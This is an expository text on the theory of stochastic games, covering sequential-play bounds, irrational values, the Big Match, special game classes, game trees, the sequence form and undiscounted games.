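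If Max moves first, the value of the resulting game is a lower bound on the original value in every state. Let T be the Shapley operator of the original game and T₋ the operator of the Max-first game, which replaces the value of each matrix with the largest of its row minimums. Max can guarantee that amount in the matrix game too, so T₋u ≤ Tu for every table u. If v\* is the table of original values, then T₋v\* ≤ Tv\* = v\*. Because T₋ is monotone, applying it repeatedly to v\* never raises any entry, and the limit is the table of values of the Max-first game. By the same argument with the roles reversed, the game in which Min moves first gives an upper bound.

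The bounds can be far apart. If the players repeat matching pennies forever with γ = 0.8, the value is 0 and the bounds are −5 and 5. The bounds are equal exactly when every state's matrix at v\* has a saddle point in pure choices. For example, suppose Min had to commit to "pay" or "return" in the running example while Max was still choosing at A. The rows of A's matrix would be (1, 1) for "stop" and (2.4, 20/17) for "go". The pair (go, return) is a saddle point, so hiding the moves would not change the value.

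The Max-first game gives a lower bound and a policy that Max can use in the original simultaneous-move game. This policy guarantees Max at least that bound, even against an opponent who sees each of Max's moves before choosing a reply. Min's policy from the Max-first game can't be used in the original game, because it depends on Max's current move, which Min no longer sees.

### Irrational values

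Consider a game with one state and γ = 1/2, in which each player picks 1 or 2. If both pick 1, Max receives 1 and they play again. If both pick 2, Max receives 1 and play ends. If they pick different numbers, Max receives nothing and play ends. Writing v for the value of the game, the matrix is

| | Min picks 1 | Min picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Max picks 1** | 1 + v/2 | 0 |
| **Max picks 2** | 0 | 1 |

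The formula for two-by-two tables gives v = (1 + v/2)/(2 + v/2), which simplifies to v² + 3v − 2 = 0. The positive solution is v = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.562. Under the optimal policies, each player picks 1 with probability (5 − √17)/2 ≈ 0.438, which is also irrational. If Max has to move first, the value is 0, and if Min does, it is 1. These whole numbers bound the irrational value of the simultaneous game.

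Value iteration from zero gives 1/2, 5/9, 23/41 and 105/187, the last of which is within 0.0001 of the value. It never reaches the value exactly, because the value is irrational and every number it produces is rational. Strategy iteration never reaches it either, because in this game it produces an infinite sequence of rational mixed strategies.

For a general discount factor γ, the equation is γv² + (2 − γ)v − 1 = 0. At γ = 5/6 its solution happens to be rational, v = 3/5. Avrachenkov and colleagues show that the values are algebraic by constructing a similar polynomial equation for each state, in which the only unknowns are γ and that state's value. A finite procedure finds these equations, but it may take extremely many steps.

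Irrational values also occur without discounting. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen give a game in which all rewards and transition probabilities are rational, but the long-run average reward per step under optimal play is √3.

### The ordered field property

An ordered field is a set of numbers, such as the rationals, that is closed under addition, subtraction, multiplication and division and has an order that respects these operations. A class of games has the ordered field property if every game whose data lie in an ordered field has a solution in the same field. Turn-based games have this property, but it can fail when both players move at the same time.

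Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games, Practical Motivation and the Orderfield Property for Special Classes*, traces the failure to a product of unknowns. Max is looking for a mixture and a table of values at the same time, and the mixture multiplies the values of the next states. In the one-state game, Max wants the largest v for which some probability p satisfies

v ≤ p · (1 + v/2) and v ≤ 1 − p.

The term p · v/2 makes the problem nonlinear. In a turn-based game, p only needs to be 0 or 1, and once p is fixed, the equations are linear.

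Vrieze notes that having to approximate solutions does little harm in discounted games, because a small error in the policy changes the payoff only slightly. When the payoff is a long-run average, however, a small change in a stationary policy can change the payoff a lot.

### Comparing sums of square roots

Even answering a yes-or-no question exactly, such as whether the value of a game is at least 1/2, runs into the square-root-sum problem, which is to decide whether √a₁ + … + √aₖ ≤ K for given whole numbers a₁, …, aₖ and K. A computer can approximate the roots, but it may need many digits. For instance, √2 + √3 + √47 is about 10.002, but if each root is rounded to two decimals, the sum is exactly 10. Nobody has proved that a number of digits polynomial in the length of the input is always enough. Elder (2026), in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*, describes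 a polynomial-time method as a longstanding open problem. Exact ties are easy to detect, because they occur only when every aᵢ is a perfect square, so the difficulty is with near ties.

A small game like the one above has a value that contains a square root. If chance decides at the start which of several such games the players enter, the value of the whole game is a weighted sum of square roots. Etessami and Yannakakis (2007), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, proved that deciding whether the value of one of Shapley's games reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem. Turn-based games avoid this obstacle because their values are fractions of manageable length.

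OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in November 2026, but it does not settle the comparison. Elder points out that a linear constraint x ≥ √a would need √a itself in the input.

Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, strengthened the hardness result for games scored by the probability of reaching a target or by long-run average reward. They showed that the threshold question is at least as hard as deciding whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications gives a positive number. The arithmetic problem is difficult because repeated squaring can produce numbers with exponentially many digits. The result holds even without chance moves and with only two actions per player in each state.

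The proof uses states that multiply. Let x and y, both between −1 and 1, be the chance of winning minus the chance of losing in two later states. The matrix game

| | Min: left | Min: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Max: up** | 1/2 + (x − y)/4 | −1/2 + (x + y)/4 |
| **Max: down** | −1/2 − (x + y)/4 | 1/2 − (x − y)/4 |

has value xy/8. Both players must randomise to reach it. A state where only one player chooses takes a maximum or a minimum, and a chance state takes an average, so a single turn-based state cannot multiply two values.

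In the other direction, Asadi and Chatterjee proved that the threshold question and its negation each reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class of problems that reduce to this one is called ∃ℝ. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) presents a proof written by ChatGPT that all of ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, a family of complexity classes built from counting problems. OpenAI released a similar proof a week later. Either proof improves the upper bound on the threshold question from polynomial space to the counting hierarchy.

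Approximating the values is easier than comparing them exactly. For a discounted game, *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) shows that approximating the values to any accuracy reduces to finding a fixed point of a monotone function on a grid. Games in which a player tries to reach a target are harder, because near-optimal policies may need probabilities with exponentially many digits. Asadi and Chatterjee write these probabilities as short sums of powers of two and add lower and upper bounds on the values, which can be checked by applying the Bellman operator once. An approximate solution therefore always has a short certificate, although finding one may take exponential time.

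### The Big Match

The undiscounted game for which Gillette found no optimal stationary policy in 1957 is the Big Match. In every round Max picks Top or Bottom while Min picks Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
| **Bottom** | 0, and they play again | 1, and they play again |

The score is the long-run average reward per round. Max can pick Top only once, because doing so fixes the reward forever, and wants to pick it in a round when Min picks Left.

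Min can limit Max's expected average reward to 1/2 by choosing between two actions with a fair coin every round. If Max ever picks Top, the permanent reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If Max never does, the reward is 1 in half the rounds on average.

No stationary policy guarantees Max more than 0. If Max picks Top with some fixed positive probability, Min can always pick Right, so Max eventually picks Top and the reward is 0 from then on. If Max never picks Top, Min can always pick Left, and Max again gets 0.

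Letting the probability of Top depend on the round number doesn't help Max either. If Max is certain to pick Top at some point, Min always picks Right. Otherwise, the chance that Max picks Top for the first time after round n shrinks to zero as n grows. Min picks Right until that chance is below ε and Left from then on, so Max averages at most ε.

It took until 1968 for David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson to show that Max can nevertheless get as close to 1/2 as desired. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) gives their policy. Max keeps count of m, the number of times Min has picked Right minus the number of times Min has picked Left, and picks Top with probability

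1/(m + M + 1)²,

where M is a whole number that Max chooses in advance. A Min who favours Right is paying Max 1 in most rounds, so Max has little reason to gamble and Top becomes rare. A Min who favours Left pays little but makes Top more likely, at just the time when Top would pay 1 forever. At m = −M, Max picks Top for certain. The policy secures an average of M/(2(M + 1)), which is 0.45 for M = 9 and 0.495 for M = 99.

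With discounting, the same game has a stationary solution. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) notes that the value is 1/2 at every discount factor if we multiply the discounted total by 1 − γ to keep it between 0 and 1. Max's optimal policy is to pick Top with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) in every round, which is 1/6 for γ = 0.8 and 1/101 for γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, this policy approaches "never pick Top", which guarantees Max nothing when the score is the long-run average.

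Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in the early 1980s that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a value under average reward, equal to the limit of the discounted values. Attia and Oliu-Barton remark that this result relies on the players observing the rewards as they play.

Researchers have also studied how much a player must remember to play near-optimally. According to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025), the early near-optimal policies used memory proportional to the number of rounds played. Later work on the Big Match reduced this to a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and then to a fixed number of memory states for a player who also knows the round number. Memory matters even more in some other games. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, in *The Value 1 Problem Under Finite-memory Strategies for Concurrent Mean-payoff Games*, describe a four-state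 game in which stationary policies guarantee nothing, while a policy with unlimited memory can get as close as desired to 1, the highest possible average.

None of this affects turn-based games, where deterministic stationary policies remain optimal under average reward.

### Classes between turn-based and general games

Several kinds of game let both players act at once and still keep some of the good properties of turn-based games. The table covers zero-sum games:

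| Class | Deterministic optimal policies | Rational values for rational data | Stationary optimal policies under average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | yes | yes | yes |
| Additive reward and transition | yes | yes | yes |
| Single-controller | not always | yes | yes |
| Switching-control | not always | yes | yes |
| General simultaneous-move | not always | not always | not always |

In a single-controller game, both players affect the rewards, but only one affects the next state. In Vrieze's example, an inspector visits one site a day while a violator tries to operate at another. The state is the inspector's current site, which determines the travel costs, and the violator cannot affect it.

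If Min is the controller, Max's mixture no longer multiplies the values of the next states, because p(s′ | s, b) does not depend on Max's action. Max's constraints become

v(s) ≤ Σ r(s, a, b) α(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, b) v(s′) for every state s and every action b of Min,

where α(s, a) is the probability that Max takes action a in state s. These constraints are linear in v and α, so one linear programme solves the game and its solution is rational.

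*On Completely Mixed Stochastic Games* (Das, Parthasarathy and Ravindran, 2017) gives an example with two states. The rows of the reward table are (2, 0) and (0, 2) in state 1, and (3, −1) and (−1, 3) in state 2. The next state is state 1 if Min chooses the left column and state 2 if Min chooses the right. In each state, both players should choose each action with probability 1/2. Max then earns 1 per round on average, so both states have value 5 at γ = 0.8.

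The Big Match is not a single-controller game, since Max decides when the reward becomes permanent and Min decides which reward it will be.

In a switching-control game, the player who controls the transitions can change from state to state. Vrieze gives the example of two-party politics, where each party's chances at the next election depend mainly on what the current president does. Every turn-based game is a switching-control game. Vrieze's algorithm finds the exact solution in finitely many rounds. Each round fixes one player's mixed actions in the states that player controls, then solves the resulting single-controller game to get the mixed actions to fix in the next round.

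In a game with additive rewards and transitions, each player contributes a separate term:

r(s, a, b) = r₁(s, a) + r₂(s, b)

p(s′ | s, a, b) = p₁(s′ | s, a) + p₂(s′ | s, b).

If two fishing companies draw on the same stock and each one's catch reduces next year's fish by its own amount, every entry of a state's matrix is the sum of a number that depends only on Max's action a and a number that depends only on Min's action b. Max can maximise the first number and Min can minimise the second without knowing the other's action, so neither needs to randomise and both sequential bounds equal the value.

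These games can be rewritten as turn-based games. In each state, Max's terms p₁ must add up to the same total w whatever Max does, and Min's terms must add up to 1 − w. The next state is therefore drawn as if a biased coin decided whose action counts, choosing Max's with probability w. Making the coin toss explicit gives a turn-based game in which chance picks the owner of each new state. If w is strictly between 0 and 1, dividing r₁ by w and r₂ by 1 − w keeps the expected rewards the same.

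Values are also rational when each reward is a term for the state plus a term for the pair of actions, and the transitions depend only on the actions. The players can then solve a single matrix game, with entries r(a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | a, b) r(s′), and use the same mixture in every state. Vrieze notes that the ordered field property can fail if either condition is dropped, and that no exact description of the games with this property had been found.

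## How does a turn-based stochastic game relate to a game tree?

Game theorists usually describe chess or poker with a tree that starts at the opening position and branches into every possible move. A turn-based stochastic game describes play by its current state instead. The two descriptions are equivalent for finite games in which both players see everything. But trees can also represent hidden cards, and stochastic games can go on forever, so neither covers all the games the other can.

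### What a game tree contains

An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree. It has four parts:

- a finite tree, in which each node stands for one possible history of play and the root stands for the start;
- an owner for every node where play continues, which is either a player or chance, with fixed probabilities for the branches at chance nodes;
- a payoff at every leaf (a node where play ends), which in a two-player zero-sum game is a single number that Min pays Max;
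- a grouping of each player's nodes into information sets. A player cannot tell apart the nodes in one information set, so the same actions must be available at all of them, and a policy must treat them all alike.

A game has perfect information if every information set contains just one node. Chess and backgammon have perfect information, and poker does not.

If we cut off the running example after three steps, play from A can take five courses, each ending at a leaf. The leaf's payoff is the discounted total of the rewards along the way:

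| Course of play | Payoff to Max |
|---|---|
| stop | 1 |
| go, pay | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| go, return, chance ends play | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| go, return, chance leads back to A, stop | 0.8 + 0.64 × 1 = 1.44 |
| go, return, chance leads back to A, go | 0.8 + 0.64 × 0 = 0.8 |

State A appears twice in this tree, once as the root and once after "return", because a node stands for a whole history.

Information sets can also represent forgetting. A player has perfect recall if they always remember what they knew and chose at earlier moves. Suppose a player picks left or right twice but has forgotten the first pick by the time of the second. By tossing one coin before play, the player can pick left twice or right twice with probability 1/2 each. Independent random choices at the two moves cannot produce this pattern, because the two probabilities of "left" would have to multiply to 1/2, and so would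 the two probabilities of "right".

Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that only forgetting causes this gap. If a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy (one random choice among complete plans) has an equivalent behavioural strategy, meaning one that reaches every node with the same probability. Foo and Schipper (2026) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks omit. If every mixed strategy has such an equivalent, the game must have perfect recall. Players in a perfect-information game always have perfect recall because each node identifies the whole history.

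### Working backwards from the leaves

Kuhn's 1953 paper is also the usual reference for a second theorem, that every finite game with perfect information, with any number of players, has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises and which remains an equilibrium when play starts from any node. The proof in Etessami's *Games of Perfect Information* is also an algorithm, known as backward induction. It starts at the leaves and moves up the tree. At a chance node, it averages the values of the branches. At a player's node, it picks the branch that is best for that player and copies its value. Choices in one branch do not affect what happens in another, so the solutions of the branches can be combined without adjustment.

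In the three-step tree, Max's last choice is between 1.44 for stopping and 0.8 for going, so Max stops. The chance node before it is worth ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 1.44 = 1.12. Min's choice is between 1.12 for returning and 2.4 for paying, so Min returns. At the root, Max's choice is between 1 for stopping and 1.12 for going, so Max goes.

The result, 1.12, is also what the third application of the Bellman operator gave for A, because the two calculations are the same. Write V_n for the table after n applications of T to a table of zeros. Take a node that play reaches after t steps, with state s, discounted reward c collected so far and n steps left. Its value in the tree is

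c + γᵗ V_n(s).

The second visit to A has c = 0.8, t = 2 and n = 1, which gives 0.8 + 0.64 × 1 = 1.44. When the owner of s compares actions, c and γᵗ are the same for all of them. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which action is best, so the choice depends only on s and n. Backward induction on a cut-off game is value iteration started from zeros, except that it repeats the same calculation at every node with the same state and number of steps left.

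Kuhn's theorem also applies to games that are not zero-sum. For example, the NoSDE game of Zinkevich and colleagues has no stationary deterministic equilibrium, but if we stop the game after a fixed number of steps, backward induction finds a deterministic equilibrium.

Programs that search game trees can skip parts of them by alpha-beta pruning. If Max has an action worth 5 and finds that Min can answer a different action with a result worth 4, Max can reject that action without examining Min's other answers. Etessami describes this method and the usual way to limit a search, which is to stop at a fixed depth and use estimates in place of the true values. In a discounted game, the contraction property implies that if the estimates k steps down are wrong by at most ε, the value at the root is wrong by at most γᵏε. With γ = 0.8 and a search ten steps deep, the error at the root is at most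 about a tenth of ε.

### Turning a stochastic game into a tree

A turn-based game can be unrolled from a fixed starting state for H steps into a game tree, with one node for every history of at most H steps. Each information set contains a single node because both players see every past state and action.

Cutting off a discounted game after H steps changes its value little when H is large. In the running example, every reward is between 0 and 3, so the discounted rewards after step H add up to between 0 and 3 × 0.8ᴴ/(1 − 0.8) = 15 × 0.8ᴴ. Whatever the players do, the total in the full game exceeds the total in the cut-off game by an amount in this range, so the values of the two games differ by at most 15 × 0.8ᴴ. A player who follows the tree's optimal policy for H steps and then acts arbitrarily loses no more than that in the full game. At H = 33 the bound is 0.0095, so the error is below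 0.01. The true error is smaller, since value iteration needed only 7 applications to get within 0.01. When rewards can be negative as well as positive, the two values still differ by at most Rγᴴ/(1 − γ), where R is the largest absolute reward, but the loss from the policy can be twice as large.

The optimal policy for the 33-step tree is almost stationary. Max goes on every visit to A except one at the last step.

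The tree for the running example has only 50 leaves for 33 steps because play can continue in only one way in each round. Most games branch much more. With two actions at every state and two chance outcomes after each action, every step multiplies the number of histories by four, so 20 steps give 4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² paths. Value iteration needs one table entry per state and step, so a game with 1,000 states needs 20,000 entries for the same 20 steps. Computing each entry takes two averages of two numbers and a comparison.

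### Turning a tree into a stochastic game

In the other direction, a finite zero-sum game tree with perfect information can be converted into a turn-based stochastic game. Each player's node becomes a state that belongs to that player, and each branch from it becomes an action that leads to the next node's state with certainty. A chance node becomes a state with a single action, whose random transition follows the tree's probabilities. A leaf becomes a state with a single action that pays the leaf's payoff and moves to the end state. The resulting game has no cycles apart from the end state's loop.

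Without discounting, the translation is complete. Every play ends and has at most one non-zero reward, so its total reward equals the payoff in the tree. The Bellman equations also have a unique solution once we fix the end state's value at 0.

If the game has a discount factor, we need to adjust the payoffs, because otherwise late payoffs would count for less than they do in the tree. Suppose Max can choose between a leaf paying 1 now and a leaf paying 1.2 two steps later. Max prefers the 1.2 in the tree, but at γ = 0.8 it is worth only 0.768. We can correct for this by replacing the payoff u of a leaf at depth d with u/γᵈ, which discounting brings back to u. At γ = 0.8, a payoff of 1 at depth 10 becomes a reward of about 9.3, and at depth 200 it becomes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹. The number of digits needed to write these rewards grows only in proportion to the depth. Alternatively, we can lengthen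 the short branches with dummy states until every leaf has the same depth D. Discounting then multiplies all payoffs by γᴰ, which changes nobody's choices.

Unrolling a game into a tree and then translating the tree back gives a game with one state per history, not the original game. The 20-step game with 1,000 states would become a game with more than a trillion states.

### What the state adds

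Nodes of a game tree can safely be merged into one state when the same player moves at each of them and play can continue in the same ways with the same consequences. Noughts and crosses, for example, has 255,168 different complete games but only 5,478 positions, counting the empty board. The best move depends on the position, not the order in which the marks appeared.

A game's graph can be exponentially smaller than its game tree. Etessami illustrates this with Boolean circuits, where an OR gate acts as Max, an AND gate acts as Min, and the inputs are wins and losses. A gate whose output feeds many others appears once in the circuit but many times in the corresponding game tree. Backward induction works directly on the circuit. Andersson, Hansen and colleagues note in *Deterministic Graphical Games Revisited* that it works on the graph of any game without cycles, in time proportional to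 the graph's size.

Etessami estimates that the game tree of chess has 5²⁰⁰ nodes, or about 6 × 10¹³⁹, assuming around 5 moves per position and a depth of 200. Chess has far fewer positions, though still too many to list.

States also allow cycles, which a finite tree cannot contain. In the running example, play can go from A to B and back any number of times. Backward induction has no last move to start from, so we solve the game by finding the fixed point of the Bellman operator instead.

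Working backwards is still possible in some games with cycles. Chess programmers build endgame tables by retrograde analysis, which starts from the checkmate positions and works back through the moves that lead to them. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. When no more positions qualify, the rest are draws, including those where play could repeat forever. Andersson and colleagues extend the method to chance-free games whose leaves have arbitrary payoffs and where endless play pays 0. Their method first sorts the payoffs, and it solves a game with n leaves and m moves in time of order m + n log n. The method does not carry over directly to games with chance moves, because an average of several payoffs can fall between any two of them, and its place in the order is unknown until the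 game is solved.

The earliest theorem of game theory was about positions, not trees. Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess contains no backward induction, according to Schwalbe and Walker's *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997), though textbooks often credit him with using it to prove that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. The paper assumes finitely many positions but lets play go on forever, and a player can draw by postponing defeat indefinitely. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how long a forced win takes, and argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions. His reasoning was that if a position came up twice on the way to a win, White could play at its first occurrence as at the second and win sooner. Dénes König pointed out that this assumes Black would also reply the same way both times. According to Schwalbe and Walker,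 the first proof by backward induction seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book.

When László Kalmár closed the gap in Zermelo's argument in 1928–29, he distinguished policies that depend only on the current position from policies that depend on the whole history. He handled the second kind by defining a new game whose positions include the moves that led to them, which is the unrolled game. He proved that a player who can force a win can do so with a policy that depends only on the current position. This result is the counterpart, for win-or-lose games without chance, of the theorem that stationary policies are enough, and it came 25 years before Shapley's paper.

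A policy on a tree specifies many more actions than a policy on states. A pure tree policy specifies an action for each information set, which with perfect information means every history that ends at one of the player's nodes. If the game with 1,000 states has no fixed length, 1,000 actions, one per state, are enough to describe optimal play for both players.

### When a player cannot see the state

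Backward induction requires each node to have a value that does not depend on how play got there or what would have happened elsewhere. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to show how this condition fails when information is hidden. Only Max sees how a fair coin lands, and Max then either sells the coin or plays. Selling earns Max 0.5 on average if the coin landed heads and −0.5 if it landed tails. If Max plays, Min guesses how the coin landed. Max loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

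Suppose Min guesses heads with probability q. Playing then earns Max 1 − 2q with heads and 2q − 1 with tails, and Max compares these amounts with the sale prices:

| Min guesses heads with probability | Max's best with heads | Max's best with tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (sell) | 1 (play) | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 (play) | −0.5 (sell) | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 (either) | −0.5 (either) | 0 |

In general, Max's average payoff is the distance between q and 1/4, so Min's best choice is to guess heads a quarter of the time. If we swap the sale prices, so that tails is worth 0.5 and heads −0.5, then by symmetry Min should guess heads three quarters of the time. Keeping q = 1/4 would give Max 0.5 on average.

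The part of the tree after "play" has the same two nodes, guesses and payoffs in both versions. Min's optimal probabilities still differ, because they depend on what Max could have earned by selling. A method that uses only this part of the tree therefore cannot give the optimal probabilities in both versions.

If Min could see the coin, the difficulty would disappear. Min would always guess correctly, and Max would lose 1 by playing, whatever the sale prices were. The two nodes would be separate states, each with its own value and best action.

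Giving Min a belief about which node play has reached does not fix the problem, because Max can change strategy. Brown and Sandholm call this approach unsafe. Suppose Max has been playing with heads 3/4 of the time and with tails 1/2 of the time. After seeing Max play, Min should believe that the coin shows heads with probability 3/5, and the best reply to that belief is always to guess heads. Max can then switch to selling with heads and playing with tails, which earns 0.75 on average. In their example, Min's original policy was poor. It guessed heads half the time, guessed tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeited, which also gives Max 1. Max could earn only 0.5 against that policy, so solving the subgame with a correct belief made Min easier to exploit.

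A safe method must also account for what Max could get elsewhere. Against Min's original policy, playing is worth 0 to Max with heads and 0.5 with tails. Max cannot gain if Min switches to a policy that raises neither value. Here, Min can guess heads with any probability from 1/2 to 3/4. The best of these, 1/2, still lets Max earn 0.25. Min can do better because Max can already get 0.5 by selling with heads, so Min can safely let Max expect up to 0.5 from playing with heads. Min can then use the optimal probability of 1/4. Brown and Sandholm's method uses this extra allowance, but must divide it when it could apply to several subgames. Their techniques were part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points.

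### A linear programme for trees with hidden information

Since the parts of such a tree depend on each other, one approach is to solve the whole tree at once. One way to do this is to list every complete plan of each player and solve the resulting matrix game, but the number of plans grows very quickly with the size of the tree. For example, a player who receives one of 20 cards and then chooses between two options has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 plans, because each plan assigns an option to every card.

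The sequence form, which Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed in the 1990s, avoids the list. A sequence is the string of a player's own moves on the way to a node, and the player with 20 cards has only 41, the empty sequence and two for each card. A policy gives each sequence a weight, the product of the probabilities of its moves. If Min chooses a with probability 0.6 and later b with probability 0.5, the sequence "a, b" has weight 0.3. Two linear conditions describe all possible weights. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at each information set, the weights of the sequences that add one of the possible actions sum to the weight of the sequence that led there.

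The conditions require perfect recall, because otherwise one information set could follow several different sequences of the player's own moves. Dividing a sequence's weight by the weight of the same sequence without its last move gives the probability of that move.

The weights make the payoff linear in each player's policy. If a player moves twice on the way to a leaf, the payoff contains the product of two probabilities, but in the sequence form that product is a single variable. In Coin Toss, let y_H and y_T be the weights of Min's two guesses, and let u_H and u_T bound what Max can earn with heads and with tails, counting the coin's probability of 1/2. Min's linear programme is to minimise u_H + u_T subject to

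u_H ≥ 0.25 and u_H ≥ ½(y_T − y_H),

u_T ≥ −0.25 and u_T ≥ ½(y_H − y_T),

y_H + y_T = 1, with neither weight negative.

Each line for u has one inequality for selling and one for playing. The solution is y_H = 1/4 and y_T = 3/4, with u_H = 0.25 and u_T = −0.25, so the value is 0. Swapping the sale prices swaps 0.25 and −0.25 in the constraints and changes the solution to y_H = 3/4.

These inequalities resemble the ones for an MDP, where a state's value must be at least what each action gives, because Max faces a one-player problem once Min's weights are fixed. But here Min's weights are variables in the same programme.

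For any two-player zero-sum tree with perfect recall, the linear programme is proportional in size to the tree, so a computer can solve the game in time polynomial in the number of nodes. I. V. Romanovskii published an equivalent result in Russian in 1962, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades.

This does not provide the missing linear programme for turn-based stochastic games. Backward induction is already faster on a tree with perfect information, but the tree of a stochastic game grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a game with cycles, we also cannot use linear constraints on sequence weights to make a policy stationary. If Max goes with probability p at every visit to A, the sequence "go" has weight p and "go, go" must have weight p², which is not a linear condition. Giving each visit its own weight restores linearity, but the unlimited game then has infinitely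 many variables.

### A model that covers both

*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) defines a wider class, factored-observation stochastic games, and derives trees from them. Such a game has a set of world states and any number of players. In each state, some, all or none of the players are active, and the active players choose actions at the same time. The next state is random and depends on the current state and the actions, and each player has a reward function. Every player then receives a private observation and a public one that everybody sees. A player's policy can depend on the full sequence of their own actions and observations.

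A turn-based stochastic game is the case in which two players have opposing goals, only one player acts at a time, and a public observation reveals the action and the new state. If both players act at once, the game is a simultaneous-move stochastic game. Coin Toss requires a state for each side of the coin, a private observation that shows Max the side, and a public observation that shows Min only whether Max sold or played.

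Kovařík and colleagues assume that play ends with probability 1. This holds for a discounted game if we read γ as the probability that play continues after each turn.

The conversion to a tree first replaces simultaneous choices with consecutive ones that the other players do not see. In matching pennies, for example, the second player chooses without seeing the first player's choice. The conversion then unrolls the states into histories and puts two histories in the same information set for a player if that player has had the same actions and observations in both. The resulting tree always has perfect recall.

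Conversely, Kovařík and colleagues prove that every timeable tree with perfect recall comes from some factored-observation game. A tree is timeable if we can give each node a time so that times increase by at least one unit from each node to the next along every path, and all nodes in an information set have the same time. A tree fails this condition if, for example, chance decides which of two players moves first and neither of them learns the order. Each player's information set would then need an earlier time than the other's, which is impossible. They argue that real games between people cannot work like this, because people can keep track of time and remember what they have learned.

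The traditional tree omits some information that the stochastic form keeps. It records what a player knows only at that player's own turns, so it does not determine which facts are public. Kovařík and colleagues give two games that differ in what the players know between turns but have the same traditional tree. They also consider an earlier method for reconstructing public information from a tree. On one line of play in limit Texas hold'em, where a player might expect 12 public stages, the method finds 5, and these do not match the betting rounds. Public information matters for solving large games because methods like Brown and Sandholm's use it to identify the parts of a game they can treat separately.

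### How the classes overlap

For this comparison, trees are finite, as in the definition above, and stochastic games have finitely many states:

| Class | Decision-makers | What players may be unable to see | Can play go on without limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one | nothing | yes |
| Turn-based stochastic game | two | nothing | yes |
| Simultaneous-move stochastic game | two | the opponent's current action | yes |
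| Extensive-form game | any number | any past move, including chance moves | no |
| Factored-observation stochastic game | any number | any past move, including chance moves | yes, if play ends with probability 1 |

Turn-based games lie between MDPs and extensive-form games because they add an opponent to the MDP but lack the hidden information that extensive-form games allow. However, the three classes are not nested. Every MDP is a turn-based game, but a turn-based game with a cycle, such as the running example, has no finite tree that represents it exactly. Coin Toss is an extensive-form game but not a turn-based stochastic game. The games that are both turn-based games and two-player zero-sum trees are those that have perfect information and always end within a fixed number of steps.

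Some games fall outside both classes. Poker played until one player is broke, for example, has hidden cards and no fixed limit on the number of hands. Such games can be much harder to analyse. Bertrand and colleagues study one kind, in which one player tries to reach a target state, the other tries to avoid it, and both receive only signals about the state. Their algorithm for deciding whether the second player can avoid the target for certain tracks every set of states that this player might consider possible. With 30 states there are about a billion such sets, compared with 30 entries in a value table when both players see the state.

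The classes do form a chain if trees may be infinite, because every turn-based game then has a corresponding tree. But some guarantees fail for infinite trees in general. Kuhn's proof starts at the leaves, and an infinite path has no leaf. Etessami notes that in some infinite win-or-lose games with perfect information and no chance, neither player has a winning strategy, although the proof that such games exist uses the axiom of choice. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that one player always has a winning strategy if the set of winning plays is a Borel set, meaning one built from simple sets by countably many standard operations. That condition covers any goal of the form "reach this state".

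## What changes when future rewards are not discounted?

At γ = 0.8, a reward due in 30 steps is multiplied by about 0.001. Such discounting makes little sense for a machine that has to run well for years, or for a chess player who wants to win and does not mind when. Without discounting, both players in a turn-based game still have optimal policies that are stationary and deterministic under the usual ways of scoring. However, the proof for discounted games no longer works, because it relies on a contraction that does not hold at γ = 1.

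### Why the contraction proof fails

At γ = 1 the Bellman operator T is still monotone, and adding a constant c to every entry of v now adds exactly c to every entry of Tv. Applying T therefore never moves two value tables further apart, but it does not always bring them closer. Akian and colleagues call such an operator nonexpansive. A nonexpansive operator can have no fixed point, one or infinitely many.

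The running example still has a value without discounting. Its equations become v(A) = max(1, v(B)) and v(B) = min(3, 1 + ½ · v(A)), and the only solution is 2 in both states. The total reward stays finite because every "return" ends play with probability 1/2.

Now change the rules so that whenever play would have ended, it starts again at A. The operator becomes

(Tv)(A) = max( 1 + v(A), v(B) )

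(Tv)(B) = min( 3 + v(A), 1 + v(A) ) = 1 + v(A)

No value table v satisfies v = Tv, because v(A) would have to be at least 1 + v(A). T maps (0, 0) to (1, 1) and (10, 10) to (11, 11), so the two tables stay 10 apart however many times we apply T.

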